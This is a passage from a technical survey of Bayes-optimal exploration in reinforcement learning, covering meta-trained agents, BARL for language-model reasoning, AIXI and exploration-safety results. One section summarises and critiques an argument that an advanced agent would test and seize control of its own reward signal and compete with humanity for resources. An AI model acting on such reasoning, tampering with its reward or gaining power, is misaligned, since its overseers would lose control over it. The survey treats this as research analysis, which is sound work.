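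The three-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has learned to play safe but not yet to respond to what it observes. If it tries the risky action once and then plays safe regardless of the outcome, it averages 0.5 + 1.10 = 1.60, which is less than the 1.65 from constant safe play. Training will discourage the risky action, although trying it would increase the average return if the network also learned to repeat it after a success. The problem gets worse when exploration gives up more reward or requires many correct steps. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random actions and reducing the randomness slowly, so that training includes the results of unpromising choices before the policy settles.

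Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for BEB, the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic version of posterior sampling. They suggest that RL² does well on short tasks because it learns to exploit early when there is too little time to learn the whole MDP.

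### Learning an explicit belief

The belief in RL² is implicit in the network's memory. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train a network to produce an explicit approximate belief. They describe each task by a short list of numbers, m, whose meaning the system learns for itself. A recurrent encoder reads the history up to step t and outputs a probability distribution q_t over m. A second network, the decoder, uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come. For each step, training increases

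E[log p(run | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term is higher when the decoder's predictions are more accurate. The second measures how much the new belief differs from the previous one. Together, the terms favor changing the belief only as much as better predictions justify. The policy receives the physical state and q_t, which together approximate a hyperstate. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and does no planning. Without the decoder and this extra objective, VariBAD reduces to RL².

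Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with the exact Bayes-optimal policy in a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because the agent walks to one sampled location at a time and often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

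In four simulated locomotion problems, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, began to do well in the third. These problems are a weaker test of exploration than the grid, since in two of them the agent only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. There was also no exact Bayes-optimal policy available for comparison, so the grid provides better evidence that VariBAD approximates one.

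### Comparing trained agents with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks with known solutions. They trained LSTM networks, a type of recurrent network, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. They compared the networks' predictions with those of the exact Bayesian predictor, and the networks' bandit rewards with those of an agent that used Gittins indices. Across ten training runs per task, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions.

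Similar behaviour could still come from different internal calculations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memory states. They trained a separate network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated state led to the same outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, so the LSTM's memory contained the information in the exact belief. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the LSTM remembers details that a Bayesian agent would discard, such as whether the first of three flips was heads or tails.

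This evidence about internal states is weaker for the bandits. Even untrained networks often matched the Bayes-optimal states about as well as trained ones did, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state. A good match can therefore show that the information is present without showing that the network learned to use it, for which the near-optimal rewards are better evidence.

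The experiments show that ordinary training can find a Bayes-optimal policy when the task is short and the belief is simple. In a two-armed bandit with success-or-failure rewards, the agent only has to remember four counts, the successes and failures of each arm. A large model may face tasks whose relevant history can't be summarized so briefly, and researchers usually have no exact solution to compare the model with. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. The 50-arm result for RL² shows that training can fail to converge to the optimal policy even in a bandit. Researchers could use Mikulik and colleagues' translation method to compare larger agents with each other, but they would need histories that cover most of what those agents might encounter.

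### Unfamiliar tasks and ambiguity

Even a perfectly trained agent is Bayes-optimal only for its training distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to fail on other tasks because the encoder will infer the wrong belief and the policy will not have learned how to respond to beliefs that never arose in training. A planner such as BAMCP can also have a bad prior, but it computes a new plan for each belief it reaches. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that large errors in the decoder's predictions could indicate that a task is unfamiliar and that the agent needs more training.

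*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) points out a related limit. Suppose an agent can draw from either a box of marbles that always pays 0 or a box of blue marbles whose payoff is unknown. A Bayesian agent that considers payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely values both boxes at 0, so it has no preference if it can draw only once. It would also be indifferent if the second box were known to contain five marbles worth 1 and five worth −1. Economists call known odds "risk" and unknown odds "ambiguity", and many people prefer to avoid ambiguity. Some theorists consider this preference irrational because the agent could adopt a prior. Others reply that it makes little sense to act confidently on a prior one has just invented.

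Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents either to avoid ambiguity or to seek it. They first trained 20 networks, each with different initial weights, on boxes of red, white and green marbles. The networks' value estimates were similar for familiar boxes but differed for boxes with new colours. A further network, which received only the mean and spread of these estimates, was then trained on boxes that also contained blue marbles. The combined agent was later tested with yellow marbles, a colour absent from all the training. It avoided them if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training and favoured them if blue marbles had carried a high reward.

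The designer therefore still has to decide how the agent should treat the unknown, by choosing what happens in the unfamiliar cases used for training. The method also depends on the networks' predictions differing on unfamiliar inputs. If they all make the same mistake, the agent can't tell that the input is unfamiliar.

### Adding planning and scale

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, combine learned beliefs with planning. Their agent simulates several possible futures, updates the belief along each one, and concentrates on the futures with higher expected reward. The policy network then learns to imitate the planner's choices. This takes more computation per decision, but it might reduce the total cost of training, because learning from long histories is expensive.

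In a small grid, raising the number of simulated futures from 8 to 32 and the depth from one step to four clearly improved performance, but in a task where the agent had to find the best value of an unknown function, more simulations made performance slightly worse. The RL² agent used for comparison failed to learn at all, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. The experiments therefore give little evidence that their method is better than a well-tuned RL² agent.

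Other researchers have scaled up the training instead. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development of meta-RL from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist agent from 2023. Its training included distillation, in which one network learns from another, and an automated curriculum, which selects the training tasks. Because the training distribution acts as the prior, a curriculum also changes the prior the agent learns.

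Hoppmann and Scholz also observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required special training schemes, and that it is hard to tell without precise measures whether these abilities are genuine meta-learning. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise unintentionally even from a single stream of data. A system with limited memory must keep returning to some memory states, and the stretches between returns act like separate tasks. When meta-learning arises this way, designers have little control over what the system learns to do.

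### Language-model reasoning as exploration

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems resembles meta-reinforcement learning. A language model receives a randomly drawn problem, writes out its reasoning, and earns a reward if its final answer is correct. The text so far serves as its memory. However, a model that has memorized the training problems can recognize each one and recall the answer, so it gains nothing from exploring. *Beyond Markovian* gives an example using GRPO, a common training method that scores several answers to the same problem against each other. A model limited to 32-token responses learned to skip its reasoning. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems.

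The BARL algorithm, introduced in the same paper, restores uncertainty during training. For each problem, the model writes five solutions. Their final answers, together with the correct one, become competing hypotheses about which answer is right. Each hypothesis defines an MDP in which a reasoning step earns more reward if it makes that answer more probable. BARL averages the value of each step over these MDPs, giving hypothesis i a weight proportional to

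(model's current probability of answer i) × Π exp(−β |r − r_i|)

The product runs over earlier steps, r is the observed reward, r_i is the reward that hypothesis i predicted, and β controls how strongly a mismatch counts. A hypothesis loses weight when its predictions are wrong, even if the model assigns its answer a high probability. Training then favours steps that switch to other candidates.

With up to six attempts per problem, BARL needed up to 50% fewer total tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy, and up to 39% fewer than a method that also rewarded progress towards the correct answer but considered no alternatives. These savings come mainly from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Across three models with up to 8 billion parameters, BARL's average score on four benchmarks was 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points above GRPO's and 0.6 to 0.7 points above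 that of the progress-reward method. The second comparison better isolates the effect of the Bayesian weighting. The untrained base model reconsidered its reasoning more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, so frequent backtracking is not a sign of efficient exploration.

*Beyond Markovian* also states a theorem that a Bayes-adaptive policy can earn exponentially more than the best memoryless policy. In the proof, which uses the binary tree described earlier, a memoryless agent has a 1/1,024 chance of finding the reward, but this is correct only if the agent makes the same choices on every descent. The agent can return to the root, and if it chooses at random each time, it has about a 63% chance of finding the reward within 1,024 descents, compared with 100% for the agent with memory. The exponential gap therefore disappears.

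The example also gives the agent feedback that a language model lacks when it solves a mathematics problem. In the tree, the agent learns whether each leaf holds the reward and can rule out those that don't. *Beyond Markovian* states that the language model has no access to rewards at test time, so it has to rule out wrong answers using its own checks, which may be mistaken. The tree more closely matches a coding agent that can run tests and see which attempts fail, a setting the paper leaves to future work.

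## AIXI and the limits of Bayes-optimal exploration

Planners such as BAMCP use a prior chosen by their designer, while meta-trained networks learn one from their training tasks. AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a single prior meant to cover every task. It gives some initial weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate, and follows the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior.

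Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI in two steps. The first combines the predictions of all these environments into a mixture, ξ:

ξ(percepts given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts given actions)

The sum runs over the environments ν, and a percept is an observation together with a reward. A prior w is universal if it gives every environment a positive weight. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The second step defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in ξ.

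Like an agent in a BAMDP, AIXI updates its belief by Bayes' rule and accounts for future learning when it plans. However, its environment has no Markov state. The next percept may depend on the entire history, so that history replaces the hyperstate. The environment may also contain traps, low-reward situations that no later action can escape. While most BAMDPs are too large to solve, AIXI is incomputable, so no algorithm could calculate all its actions exactly, however long it ran.

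### Optimality depends on the prior

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so real systems can approach it only from below. Artificial superintelligence, which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything, ranks below AIXI and above human-level AI.

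Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialized algorithm can still earn more reward than AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data.

The upper bound holds only if the agent and the score use the same prior. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter use what they call the dogmatic prior to prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

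Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The prior is still universal, because every environment keeps some weight through ξ. With ε = 0.01, ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005, so the agent's belief in ν is 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give identical predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes this figure. Departing from π earns 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. The agent will therefore keep to π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

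In the earlier three-step example, the agent gave up on a good action after one unlucky trial, but a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever trying one. Such a prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm that has a positive expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, it can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. When measured with a different universal prior, such an agent's Legg-Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The prior used for the score can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores within any given margin of the maximum.

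Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, but it doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that choose different actions at some point, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the other's.

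Leike and Hutter agree that such a contrived prior should count as unnatural, but there is still no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the new programming language and the original can each simulate the other with a short program. This may not rule out the dogmatic language, which needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the original when ε = 0.01. The original also needs only a modest number of extra bits to simulate the dogmatic language if π is simple. The proposal would still leave open how to choose the original language. Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximation to AIXI on as much relevant data as possible, in which case the choice of data would largely determine the prior.

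### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a class, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weak version for the class of all computable environments.

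*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. A safe action always yields a reward of 1/2. A second action yields 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this change never happening and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step, counting from 0, so it assigns a 1/4 chance to the second action yielding 1 from the start. The discount factor is 0.9, and always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5.

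Trying the second action once at step 0, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on. Suppose it later tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the change is still to come is now 1/103, and another trial is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't improve the odds, so the agent chooses the safe option forever. By the same calculation, any failed trial from step 9 onwards ends exploration. If the change comes at step 150, the agent will earn ½ at every later step when it could be earning 1, even though it predicts its own rewards perfectly. More generally, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may not learn to predict the consequences of actions it never tries.

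Hutter proved in 2005 that Bayes-optimal agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic MDPs if their horizon grows without limit. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 under a suitable policy, so it can recover from any mistake. A growing horizon means that the agent discounts the future less steeply over time, until the reward it might lose by trying something is negligible compared with what it might gain. The dogmatic prior violates the ergodicity condition because its main hypothesis contains a trap, and the example with the unknown step violates the horizon condition because its discount factor is fixed.

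### More exploration, and its dangers

Another remedy is to give up Bayes-optimality and explore more. Cohen and colleagues review three agents that do so. The first uses posterior sampling, following each sampled environment's best policy for increasingly long stretches. The true environment never loses all its posterior weight, so the agent samples it infinitely often. An environment that wrongly predicts higher rewards loses weight when the agent tests it. Together, these properties are enough for weak asymptotic optimality.

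The other two, BayesExp and Inq, decide when to explore using expected information gain, which is how far the agent's belief is likely to move. BayesExp explores whenever this gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and is weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on the expected gain, and is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. It needs this randomness because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Both algorithms eventually explore less and less because their priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty.

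However, asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter had already objected that an agent could achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp takes exploratory actions even when, under its own beliefs, they will probably lose a lot of reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this worry. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to values approaching the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means that the agent is eventually either destroyed or left with no recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction. They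 call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

In the proof, an agent stops trying some risky sequence of actions. Another computable environment matches the true one so far, but grants maximal reward forever the next time the agent completes that sequence. If the agent never tried again, it would be far from optimal there, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying. If each attempt has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts shrinks towards zero as n grows.

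A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, and the conclusions hold for all three agents above even if there is a heaven. The theorem gives no timescale, and "incapacitated" is a strong word for what might simply be a very secure environment. Even so, the theorem undermines asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous environments. Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

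Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It maximizes expected reward under its current belief but sometimes defers to the mentor, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy. If its effective horizon is bounded and its prior gives the mentor's policy nonzero probability, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the actions Mentee chooses itself, which could still destroy it if it generalizes badly.

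Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, and deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Only Mentee had the mentor's help, so the test mainly shows how valuable such help is. The test also didn't include a plain Bayesian agent, which might have avoided many of the traps by exploring less.

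### Experiments on the reward itself

Exploration can also teach an agent something its designers would rather it didn't act on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Suppose a screen displays a score for how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the score and passes it to the agent as reward. One hypothesis is that reward depends on the state of the world, and another is that it depends on the number the camera sees. Both fit all the agent's past observations, but the agent can test them by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the first hypothesis is ruled out, and the agent has a reason to take control of the camera.

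Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, stresses that the argument rests on six premises. In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly.
3. The agent probably has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
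4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four premises lead to the experiment and a motive to intervene. The last two support the claim that the agent could succeed even if people tried to stop it. More resources would always help it protect its reward, so it would compete with humanity for them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen's essay limits this conclusion to AI capable of taking over the world, which excludes human-level systems.

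The second premise amounts to the reasoning behind Bayes-optimal exploration, that an experiment that sacrifices little reward is worth doing if its result could greatly improve later decisions. But a Bayes-optimal agent would still leave the camera alone if its prior favored the intended hypothesis strongly enough, or if it held a dogmatic belief that touching the camera is dangerous. Whether the agent experiments therefore depends largely on premises 3 and 4, which concern its prior.

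The best-known objection is that training an agent with reward need not make reward its goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so the agent may end up trying to win at chess, say, rather than to maximize the number it receives for winning. The critics point out that people don't generally try to maximize the dopamine signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that has 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games must work out what produces reward in each one. Cohen thinks an agent that has learned this strategy would find it useful elsewhere too. Cohen also argues that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate drives as well as learned ones.

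This reply shows that a capable agent must be able to reason about the source of its reward, but not that reward must be its final goal. An agent could treat reward as evidence of success in a game without valuing it for its own sake, just as a person can know that a drug would be very pleasurable and still refuse it. Critics also question the last part of the argument, because tampering with a reward signal doesn't obviously require harming anyone. Cohen gives only a 10% chance, which the essay calls optimistic, that every dangerously advanced agent whose builders made no effort to avoid the premises would still violate at least one of them. That figure is a personal judgement, and no experiment supports it.

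### Replacing AIXI's assumptions

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that, unlike AIXI, does not model the environment. AIQI uses Bayesian prediction to estimate the discounted reward that would follow each possible action over a fixed number of steps. It takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability τ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen margin ε of the best attainable, provided that its initial hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will produce (a "grain of truth").

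AIQI never stops taking random actions, so the argument about destruction applies to it as well. If a recognizable chance of destruction keeps recurring, AIQI will eventually take the fatal sequence of actions by accident, though this can take a very long time. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires τ to be at most 0.001. With four actions to choose from, the probability that random exploration alone will produce a particular ten-step sequence on a given attempt is then about 10^−36.

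AIXI also has an advantage over AIQI when a different policy produced the history. AIXI still converges on optimal behaviour whenever some policy could do so, but AIQI may not, because it learns to predict the rewards of the policy that generated the data.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward signal with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, partly in response to the reward-intervention argument. This lets a designer specify goals other than reward but doesn't identify a safe one. A utility function that depends only on what the agent observes could still give the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

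The change also raises the question of how to interpret some of AIXI's hypotheses. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities they assign to the next percept add up to less than 1. The missing probability could be the agent's chance of dying. It could also represent the agent's ignorance of what happens next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter consider assuming the worst possible continuation.

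The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before paying. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death, with no further reward. If it means ignorance, and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

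AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world. It considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of those environments can contain it or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) instead gives the agent beliefs about universes that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so its actions become evidence about the world, particularly about other agents that resemble it. If two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too, whereas under standard game theory both should defect.

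Like AIQI, these embedded agents need a grain of truth, meaning that the universes they consider must include the one that contains them. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle, so no real computer can run this version of the ideal agent.
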